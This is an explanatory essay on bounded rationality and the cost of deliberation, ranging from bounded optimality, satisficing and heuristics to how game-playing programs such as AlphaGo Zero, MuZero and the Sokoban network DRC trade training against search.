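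The social theorist Jon Elster recommended in 1983 that an agent stop deliberating at some level and act, accepting a result that is good enough. Thorstad agrees that agents should stop somewhere, but says Elster hasn't shown why stopping is justified. Elster's method, satisficing, is to take the first option that meets a chosen standard. The agent still needs a standard and an order in which to look at the options, and it could deliberate about both. An unexamined choice also might not be good enough.

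The two-second rule stops the regress in practice, even if two seconds is a poor limit. To tell good rules from bad ones, we need a standard for judging the agent that the agent doesn't have to apply itself.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, supply such a standard. They reject the usual ideal of always choosing the best action, because no real machine can compute the best action in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best sequence of computations for each decision is no better as an ideal, since that choice takes time too. They ask instead for the best program:

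l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with their probabilities. V is the expected utility of running program l on the machine in those environments, and argmax selects the program with the highest V. An agent that runs this program, l*, is bounded-optimal. The formula has no separate penalty for time spent thinking because V already includes the effects of delay. For example, a chess program that finds perfect moves but runs out of time loses the game.

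A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, about 2 to the power of 67 million. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. So unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is always achievable. A program can also be bounded-optimal without weighing anything, including whether to think.

Russell and Subramanian work this out for a machine that sorts mail. It reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Its recognisers are neural networks that read the postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of recognisers to run in order. When time is up, the machine uses the answer from the best recogniser that has finished.

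If the deadline is known, the best program is the most accurate recogniser that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value by c, the best program is the recogniser for which quality minus c times running time is highest. A list of several recognisers can be better than a single one only when the deadline is uncertain.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds. A fast recogniser takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If the machine runs the fast one and then the medium one, they finish after 2 and 7 seconds. There is a 50% chance that the letter arrives between those times, when the machine has only the fast answer, and a 30% chance that it arrives later. The value of the program is 0.5 × 0.2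 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium recogniser alone does equally well. But if we raise the quality of the fast recogniser to 0.3, the list becomes the better program:

| Program | Fast quality 0.2 | Fast quality 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

In a simulation with 40 recognisers, the best list did about 7% better than the best single recogniser at six letters a minute, on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly. The machine ran through a list that the designer had computed beforehand, so it did no metareasoning.

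Exact bounded optimality is difficult to prove for more complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program l has this property if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀. Here n measures how complex the environment is, V* is the program's worst result at that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster or given k times as much memory. So the program may need better hardware to match its rivals, but only by a fixed factor, however complex the environment becomes.

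The looser standard lets a designer work without knowing the deadlines. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and has the machine run them one after another. With the original three recognisers, the machine runs nothing, then the fast one twice, then the slow one. If it is four times as fast as the old machine, it has the fast answer after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. The old machine needed 2 seconds for the fast answer and 7 for the medium one. So whenever the next letter arrives, the new machine's answer is at least as good as the old one's, as long as it gets a signal to stop.

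### The designer's regress

Bounded optimality moves the question of how much to think from the agent to its designer. But the designer also has limited time and must decide how long to search for a good program. Icard reports that finding the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as the task itself, and that the same difficulty seems to apply to evolution. Russell and Subramanian, for example, don't claim to know the best chess program for their 8-megabyte machine.

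One answer is that the designer does the work only once. If designing a mail sorter takes a million units of time, and the machine sorts ten million letters, the design adds a tenth of a unit per letter. An agent that weighed its options afresh for each letter would spend time deliberating on every one. The designer can also accept a small error. Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who has to learn the recognisers and their qualities from examples. If each recogniser is within ε of the best for its speed, and each quality estimate is within δ of the truth, the finished program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the best one.

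This makes the designer's problem smaller, but the designer must still stop searching at some point and may stop at the wrong one. The regress is a weak objection to the standard itself, because a program can be the best for its machine even if nobody has proved it, just as a chess move can be the best even if the player found it by luck. The definition also depends on E, so a program that is best for one set of environments may be poor after they change, and the designer may no longer be there to replace it.

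### When a good procedure leads to a bad act

Even the best program for a limited machine will sometimes choose badly. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality. His example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is a sensible way to save time, but the traveller may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for almost $150. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that it can be rational to be irrational when thinking takes more effort than it is worth, but most philosophers find that paradoxical.

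One response is to weaken the standard for actions. The philosopher Michael Slote held that an act is right if its result is good enough, so choosing the adequate room is rational. Thorstad objects that this permits too much, such as a house seller turning down a higher price that would bring no extra risk or delay. It also fits badly with how people react to their mistakes, since the traveller would probably want to switch if shown the better room.

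Herbert Simon instead judged the act by the procedure behind it. On his view, behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so a sensible search makes the booking rational. Thorstad tests this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some errors through. If the policy was rational, Simon's approach implies that the answer "10 cents" is not irrational either.

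Thorstad judges each level separately. An act is rational if no other available act has higher expected utility, and the same test applies to procedures. The effort of searching counts against a procedure but not against the choice of a hotel room, so the traveller searched rationally but booked irrationally. Thorstad answers the regress in the same way. How to act, how to deliberate and how to control deliberation are separate problems, each with its own best answer, and an act can be rational before anyone has settled the higher-level questions. At high levels, the best answer may be not to deliberate.

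The example of a delivery robot that always uses the main road shows how the three views differ. The road is closed on 5 days in 100, and driving into a closure delays the robot by 10 minutes. The robot has notices of closures in its memory, but searching them takes a minute. Searching every day would save only half a minute a day on average, less than the search takes, so the robot does better never to search. One day the road is closed, and the robot drives into the closure even though the notice is in its memory.

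If we weaken the standard, the verdict depends on whether arriving 10 minutes late is good enough. If it is, the robot's choice would count as rational even if searching took no effort. If we judge by the procedure, the choice was rational because the rule was. Thorstad holds that the rule was rational but the choice was not, since another road was better given the robot's own information. Without the notice, the robot would only have been unlucky. It may seem harsh to call an act irrational when the robot could have avoided it only by following a worse rule. Thorstad softens this by holding that, for limited agents, the quality of the procedure usually deserves at least as much attention as that of the act.

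His description seems the most useful for a designer. The robot was rigid that day because it had the information it needed to change its route and didn't use it. That is a failure, but it isn't a reason to change the rule unless closures occur on more than 1 day in 10 or the robot can search its notices in less than half a minute.

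## When a simple rule is good enough

The argument for the delivery robot's main-road rule is that the time it saves is worth more than the accuracy it gives up. Some psychologists go further and claim that simple rules can make decisions more accurate by ignoring information, even when using that information would take no extra effort.

Icard's formula, value equals performance minus cost, shows how the two defences of heuristics differ. In the effort-saving defence, a heuristic lowers cost by more than it lowers performance, whereas in the accuracy defence it lowers cost and also raises performance. People often conflate the two, but faster hardware weakens the first and more data weakens the second.

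The defence of simple rules as a way to save effort goes back to Herbert Simon. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make it stricter by applying bounded optimality to people. They call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity. A quick rule can fail this test, because another rule might be just as quick and more accurate.

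Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, object to the traditional view that heuristics are second-best solutions that reduce effort at the expense of accuracy. A good rule may need very little information. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of a dog, which can catch a Frisbee without calculating its path by running so that its angle of view to the Frisbee stays constant.

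### Satisficing

Simon proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning that they choose an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. How well this works depends on the standard that an option has to meet.

Suppose a program looks through offers one at a time and takes the first that meets its standard. Each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the supply never runs out, and each look uses resources worth 2. If the program has an offer worth s, one more look improves on it by (100 − s)²/200 on average. This equals 2 when s is 80, so 80 is the best standard. The table compares that standard with a lower and a higher one.

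| Standard | Average number of looks | Average value of the accepted offer | Value minus cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A program that always examined 20 offers and took the best would get an offer worth 95 on average, but only 55 after subtracting the cost of examining them. Even examining six offers, the best fixed number, would leave it with 74. Satisficing does better because it stops as soon as it finds a good enough offer.

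The program does no calculation during the search, because whoever set the standard did it beforehand, using the range of offers and the cost of a look. If the range changes, the standard is wrong. If offers now run from 0 to 70, none can reach 80, so the search never ends and someone will probably notice. If offers instead run from 0 to 200, the program accepts one worth 140 on average and ends up with about 137 after costs. Raising the standard to 172 would increase that to about 172. This loss is much harder to notice, because every offer the program accepts still meets the old standard.

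### Take-the-best

An agent can save effort by considering fewer options, as in satisficing, or fewer facts about each option, as in take-the-best, a heuristic that Gigerenzer and Goldstein described in 1996. An agent uses take-the-best to predict which of two options scores higher on something it can't observe directly, such as which of two houses sold for more. The facts it uses, such as the number of bedrooms, are called cues.

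The agent first works out each cue's validity from past cases. If a cue favoured the right option R times and the wrong one W times, its validity is

v = R/(R + W)

Cases where the cue favoured neither option don't count. The agent checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that favours one option over the other, and picks that option. If no cue favours either, it guesses.

Suppose the cues are living space (validity 0.9), garage size (0.8), bedrooms (0.7) and fireplaces (0.65). Houses A and B have about the same living space. A has a bigger garage, but B has more bedrooms and fireplaces. Because living space is tied, take-the-best moves on to garage size and picks A without using the other cues. A simpler rule called tallying counts the cues that favour each house and picks B, by two to one.

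The standard statistical method, multiple regression, gives each cue a weight, chosen to fit past cases as closely as possible, and adds up the weights. It also accounts for overlap between cues. If bedrooms and fireplaces carried separate information, regression might weight them at 0.3 each against 0.4 for the garage, and pick B. If houses with more bedrooms nearly always have more fireplaces, the second cue adds little to the first, so regression might weight them at 0.15 each and pick A. Take-the-best and tallying ignore this overlap.

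### Bias, variance and noise

Regression might not predict better than a simple rule, even though it uses more of the information. We can see why by splitting the prediction error into parts.

Suppose the delivery robot has to predict how long its next trip on a side road will take. Let y be the time of that trip and f the true average for the road. The robot makes a prediction g from a sample of past trips. With a different sample it would have made a different prediction, so let ḡ be the average prediction over all the samples it might have had. The error of the prediction is then

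y − g = (y − f) + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g)

Now square both sides and take the average. The products of different brackets disappear, because the first and last brackets each average zero and the next trip's luck is unrelated to the luck of the sample. What remains is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − f)²] + (f − ḡ)² + E[(g − ḡ)²]

The first term is noise, the variation between trips that no prediction can remove. The second is the square of the bias, which is how far the method is off on average. The third is the variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another.

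Suppose the true average trip time is 32 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes between trips. One method always predicts 30 minutes. Its bias is 2 and its variance is zero, so its expected squared error, leaving out the noise, is 4. Another method predicts the average of the past trips. It has no bias, but its variance is 100 divided by the number of trips. With 10 past trips its error is 10, so the fixed guess is better. With 25 trips the two methods are equally good. With 100 trips the average has an error of 1 and is clearly better.

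So a method that ignores data can be more accurate if data are scarce and its built-in assumption is roughly right. A worse fixed guess, such as 20 minutes, would have an error of 144, and even a single past trip would be a better guide. Errors don't add up so neatly when the agent has to pick one of two options, but the same trade-off exists. Take-the-best and tallying estimate fewer quantities than regression, so they have less variance and usually more bias.

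### Contests between simple and complex methods

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested several heuristics against multiple regression in 1999. According to Collins's *Model complexity*, they used 20 real datasets on subjects such as school dropout rates and fish fertility. Each dataset had 3 to 18 cues, which the researchers split at the median into high and low. Regression fitted the known cases more closely, but take-the-best made better predictions, according to the teaching website Exploring Economics. A heuristic called Minimalist, which checks the cues in random order, did poorly. Both heuristics stop at one cue, so the success of take-the-best can't come just from ignoring information, but also depends on which cue the agent checks first.

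The amount of data also mattered. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, returned to one of the 20 datasets, which has 10 cues for the prices of 22 houses, giving 231 pairs. They trained each method on a random selection of pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Take-the-best predicted better after learning from 20 pairs, and regression predicted better after learning from 100. The data also suited take-the-best unusually well, because the two best cues had validities of 1.00 and 0.99, and an agent loses almost no accuracy by stopping at a cue that reliable.

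Investment is a harder test for complex methods, because asset prices are noisy. The simple rule is to split the money equally among the N available assets (1/N each), using no data on returns. The main alternative is to estimate each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the equal split with 14 such models on seven datasets. It used three measures: return relative to risk, the risk-free return that an investor would value as much as the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split.

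An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how an optimiser can go wrong. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, with the same risk, and their prices move almost exactly together. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor wrongly estimates one of the returns at 9%, the calculation recommends putting 635% of the money in that asset and −535% in the other, which means borrowing and selling the second asset to buy more of the first. A small error in the estimate leads to a huge error in the decision. The equal split avoids this because it doesn't use estimated returns.

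DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic optimising method needs before it can be expected to beat the equal split. With figures typical of the US stock market, it needs about 3,000 months of returns for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. The researchers stress that they use the equal split only as a benchmark and are not recommending it. In their simulations, the optimising models do better when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one.

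Seven datasets are few enough that a lucky selection could favour either side. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li drew 6,000 datasets from US stock records and tested 13 rules that were supposed to outperform the equal split. The rules did significantly better in at most 10% of the datasets, and most of the rules did worse overall.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

These contests show that simple rules can beat some complex methods, but not that ignoring information is ever the best policy. Gigerenzer and Brighton made that stronger claim in 2009, writing that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort. Parpart and colleagues reply that the heuristics beat regression only because regression uses the information badly.

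Their argument uses Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a prior, a set of assumptions about what is likely, and revises it as data come in. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the learner's mind. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so it treats every quirk of a small sample as meaningful. A variant called ridge regression adds one by choosing the weights w that minimise

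‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y is the list of past outcomes and X is the table of cues. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past cases, and the second penalises large weights. The number θ sets the strength of the prior, and when θ is zero the method is ordinary regression.

Parpart and colleagues modify this method by assuming that the learner knows which way each cue points, for instance that a bigger garage never lowers the price. They prove that as the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become equal in relative size. Because only the relative sizes affect a choice between two options, a learner with an infinitely strong prior just counts cues, which is tallying. They derive take-the-best in the same way, using a different prior that penalises only the information about overlap between cues.

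Tallying and regression are therefore the two ends of a scale, and the learner can choose any strength of prior in between. Parpart and colleagues tried the whole range on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, with 10, 20 or 115 pairs to learn from (two datasets were too small for 115). An intermediate prior predicted best in every dataset and for every amount of data. Ordinary regression also beat tallying, unlike in earlier tests. They explain that they had supplied the direction of each cue, so regression could no longer get it wrong.

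The robot's travel times work the same way. With 25 past trips, predicting 30 minutes and predicting the average of the trips both have an error of 4, again leaving out the noise. A prediction halfway between them has an error of 2. With 10 trips, the robot should give the average a weight of 29%, for an error of 2.9. With 100 trips, it should give it 80%, for an error of 0.8. At each sample size, the mixture has a lower error than either simpler method.

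The strong form of the accuracy defence therefore looks wrong, since a learner with the right prior has no reason to ignore information. But the right mixture depends on how far 30 minutes is from the true time, which the robot is trying to find out. If it has 10 past trips and wrongly gives their average a weight of 80%, its error is about 6.6, which is worse than if it had ignored the trips and predicted 30. The tests on the 20 datasets show that some intermediate prior is best, but an agent still has to find it, and a heuristic can be safer for an agent that can't.

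The reply also doesn't weaken the argument that heuristics are useful because they save effort. Parpart and colleagues set aside limits on computation and leave open whether the brain could run the intermediate methods. If it couldn't, heuristics might be an efficient approximation to them.

Tallying with fixed directions corresponds to an infinitely strong prior, so no amount of experience will correct it if a cue stops predicting the outcome.

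### How many ways of deciding an agent should have

An agent could use a quick rule for some decisions and a slower method for others. "Dual-process" theories describe human thought in a similar way, with a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why there should be two systems rather than one or many.

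In their model, an agent chooses from a limited set of systems that each do a different amount of computation. Having more systems lets the agent match its effort to the situation more closely, but choosing between them takes time and effort. The conference version, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), applies the model to a single choice between two options and to planning a series of actions under uncertainty. In both versions, the best number of systems depends on how much situations vary and how much time and effort it takes to choose between systems.

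In this invented example, an agent faces equal numbers of small, medium and large decisions, in which a mistake loses 1, 20 or 400 respectively. It could have any of three systems. The last three columns give the expected loss from mistakes plus a penalty for thinking.

| System | Error rate | Cost of thinking | Small decision | Medium decision | Large decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 80 |
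| Middling | 5% | 2 | 2.05 | 3 | 22 |
| Slow | 1% | 5 | 5.01 | 5.2 | 9 |

If the agent can have only one system, it should be the slow one, which loses a total of 19.2 over one decision of each size. The best pair is the fast and slow systems, with the fast one handling small and medium decisions, which reduces the total loss to 13.2. Adding the middling system reduces it only to 12.2.

Suppose that choosing between two systems carries a penalty of d per decision, and choosing among three carries a penalty of 2d. The agent should have all three systems if d is below about 0.33, the fast and slow pair if d is between about 0.33 and 2, and only the slow one if d is higher. If every decision were medium-sized, the agent should have only the middling system, however small d is.

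Milli and colleagues find that, under a plausible range of conditions, the best design combines a fast system that doesn't deliberate with a slower, more accurate one that does. This result is about efficiency, so it doesn't establish that people have two separate systems. The psychologist Wim De Neys criticises the assumption that fast, intuitive thinking cannot produce certain responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making programs, likewise cautions against treating the two systems as sharply separate parts of the mind.

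### Conditions for relying on a rule

An agent with a fast rule and a slow method needs to know when the rule is good enough. Let c be the cost of deliberation that the rule saves on each decision, and q the average loss from using the rule while conditions stay normal. Let p be the chance, at each decision, that conditions change so that the rule stops working. Once that happens, the agent loses L on every decision until it notices, which takes k decisions. If such changes are rare, the rule is worth using when

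q + pkL < c

For the delivery robot, c is 1 minute and q is half a minute. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that the main road closes permanently, after which each trip takes 10 minutes longer. If the robot detects the closure after 20 trips, the left side is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the rule is worth using. If it detects the closure only after 200 trips, the left side is 2.5, and the robot should search its notices every day.

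A stable environment keeps p low. A designer can test for stability by checking whether the rule does as well on recent cases as on older ones. The main-road rule would fail this test if roadworks closed the road on 30 days in 100 instead of 5. Searching would then save an average of 3 minutes a day and take only 1 minute.

Frequent feedback keeps k low, provided it covers the decisions that could be wrong. A bank whose program rejects every applicant without a credit history soon learns which borrowers repay, but not whether the rejected applicants would have. The rule could therefore be wrong for years without any sign of it in the bank's records. To test for this, the bank can count how many of the program's decisions have outcomes it will ever see, and lend to a few applicants the rule would reject.

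The formula uses averages, which makes sense only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A program that deletes any file nobody has opened for a year will free a lot of space, but it could also delete the only copy of a signed contract. The same rule is good enough if the program instead moves the files to a folder and keeps them there long enough for someone to notice they are missing. Designers can test whether errors are reversible by making one on purpose and trying to undo it.

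Some reversible errors are still expensive, so stakes need to be considered separately from reversibility. Suppose a program stops a production line at any unusual sensor reading and raises one false alarm per 100 hours of operation. This hardly matters on a packing line that restarts in a minute, but a furnace that takes two days to reheat would lose about a third of its working time. Testing the rule's accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, because the accuracy is the same in both cases.

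Finally, the agent needs a way to detect when a case falls outside the range where its rule works. Take-the-best has no such check. If it learns the order of its cues in a town where large gardens raise house prices, it will still use that order to compare any two houses in a city where buyers pay more for a short commute. Designers can test an agent by giving it cases from outside the rule's range and counting how many it flags.

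A check of this kind can be useful even if it often raises false alarms. Suppose the delivery robot could check for new notices in one second, and that notices arrive on 10 days in 100, including all 5 days when the main road is closed. If the robot checked every day and searched only when there was a notice, it would spend less than 12 minutes on checking and searching over the 100 days and save 50 minutes.

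## Doing the thinking in advance, during training

The delivery robot's main-road rule takes almost no computation because somebody compared the roads before the robot set out. Machine learning can do the same for far more situations than a person could work through. Training uses a large amount of computation once to produce a network, called a cached policy, which then chooses each action with comparatively little. Researchers call this amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading a large expense over the years that benefit from it.

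Suppose training takes T units of computation and reduces the computation for each decision from a to b. If the quicker decisions are also worse, by an average amount worth q units, training pays for itself after

n = T/(a − b − q)

decisions. With T = 900,000, a = 10 and b = 1, that is 100,000 decisions if q is zero and 180,000 if q is 4. If q is 9 or more, training never pays for itself and the agent should go on deliberating. Game programs are a good place to study how much worse the quick decisions are, because researchers can run the same network with and without search.

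### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works. Like Leela Chess Zero, the program combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that returns a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Training repeats four steps:

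1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At each turn it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it.
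2. The network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the line that led there.
3. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move.
4. When the game ends, the program records the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

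The quantity that gradient descent reduces is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search finds that A loses a group of stones, and it finishes with 320 visits to A, 1,200 to B and 80 to C. The network's new targets are therefore 20%, 75% and 5%. After training on enough positions like this one, the network favours moves like B before any search, so the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

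Most of the computation in this kind of training is search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studies AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on two simpler games. It leaves out the computation for adjusting the network because generating the games through search takes so much more. The finished network largely stores, in compressed form, the results of deliberation done during training.

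Silver and colleagues trained their largest version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games. They compared programs by Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, so it would almost never win a game against the full program.

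Still, 3,055 is close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a trained network was nearly as strong without any search.

### What search still adds in chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far amortisation can go in chess. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The calculations would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

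The largest network solved 95.4% of the 10,000 test puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move. Memorisation can't explain the network's score, since only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. But programs with similar puzzle scores can still differ in playing strength. In a tournament between programs, AlphaZero with search rated 171 points higher than the network.

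The table gives the tournament ratings. A program can choose a move directly from the network's probabilities, evaluate each legal move and take the best, or search.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Evaluating each legal move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2,299 | – |

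Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, even compared with the version that evaluates each legal move. That version deliberates by Sourbut's definition because it compares about 30 candidate moves, though it doesn't look beyond the first move. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays in the same way, so it still compares moves even though it is described as playing "without search". By Sourbut's definition, only the programs in the first column react.

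Stockfish's ratings in the same tournament show the benefit of choosing what to compute. Its rating was 2,711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which is about 1.5 seconds per position, and 2,935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves.

The largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, against people in fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of players may not be comparable, or that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When several moves all looked like certain wins, the network also sometimes switched between plans and let the opponent draw, because it had no memory of its earlier moves. To prevent this, the researchers used Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so these games were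 not entirely free of search.

Doing the work in advance didn't make each move quick to compute, either. Ruoss and colleagues call their networks impractically slow for computer tournaments, since a large network has to evaluate every legal move. They acknowledge that the Leela team's networks, designed specifically for chess and described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), play better at a similar size and with less computation.

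More recent networks have gone further without comparing moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network that is said to reach grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. The evidence includes a 5–0 win against a human rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These ratings are on a different scale from the 2,895, so they can't be compared with it directly. Comparing one network with and without search is more informative.

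### Where planning helps

Go and chess programs search with the exact rules of the game. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns its own model of the environment and searches with that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model only has to predict what the search uses, namely rewards, good moves and the value of a situation. It doesn't have to predict what the agent will see.

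Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched off parts of MuZero's search to find out where it helps. They used eight tasks, including video games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and controlling simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained agent scores 0% and the full version of MuZero scores 100%.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
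|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead when learning) | 46.7% |
| To calculate what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it gives the network better moves to imitate and leads the agent into more useful situations to learn from. Search after training adds much less in the median task, with two exceptions. It is crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

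Extra search can also lower performance. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than normal. Errors in the learned model probably add up over longer sequences of simulated actions. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator raised scores by only about 2 points. A search that tried every action in turn, without favouring those the network rated as likely, performed very poorly even with the simulator. It reached situations the agent had rarely visited, and the network's evaluations of them were badly wrong.

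Search also gave agents little protection when conditions changed. The researchers trained agents for a simplified Pac-Man game on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on a different kind of maze. Searching with the simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes. More searching doesn't fully make up for poor evaluations, and even Go programs that search have blind spots.

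### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by training in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then tested saved versions on the largest board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could reach the same level of play using about a fifteenth of the search computation.

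The tenfold increase in training computation applies to the whole training run, while the saving in search applies to a single decision. Suppose training takes 1 million units and each decision takes 1 unit of search. Ten times the training adds 9 million units and saves 14/15 of a unit per decision, so it reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million decisions. Search is therefore the better use of computation for a program that will play a few thousand games, and training is better for one that millions of people use every day.

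Jones had expected search to improve play with much less compute than training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the moves in every position that might come up. He was surprised that training could replace search so easily.

Extra training can replace search only until the search has shrunk to a single position, when there is nothing left to remove. In the range where training helped, a tenfold increase raised the rating by about 500 points. If Go followed the same rate, which it may not, AlphaGo Zero's network without search would need nearly 20,000 times as much training to match the full program with search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses the same problem for language models, which is how to divide a fixed budget between training a stronger model and letting it compute more when it answers.

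### Planning inside a network

A network that runs without a search program might still have learned to search internally. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that plays Sokoban well. DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

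Researchers can give DRC time to think by showing it the same position repeatedly before letting it move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six such steps increase its success rate by 4.7% and help more on harder levels. On the levels that DRC solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

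DRC also sometimes gains thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its score by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to read its planned moves and found that the plans were less accurate at the start of a circle than at comparable moments (51% against 68%). The plans also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. When the researchers gave DRC six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. DRC seems to have learned a rough version of the stopping rule, delaying while the plan is poor and a mistake would be permanent, and then acting.

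In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for this to count as planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them in choosing its actions. Their probes read the direction in which the agent expected to push a box off each square. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, DRC planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first wouldn't work. Altering the plans changed what the agent did. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

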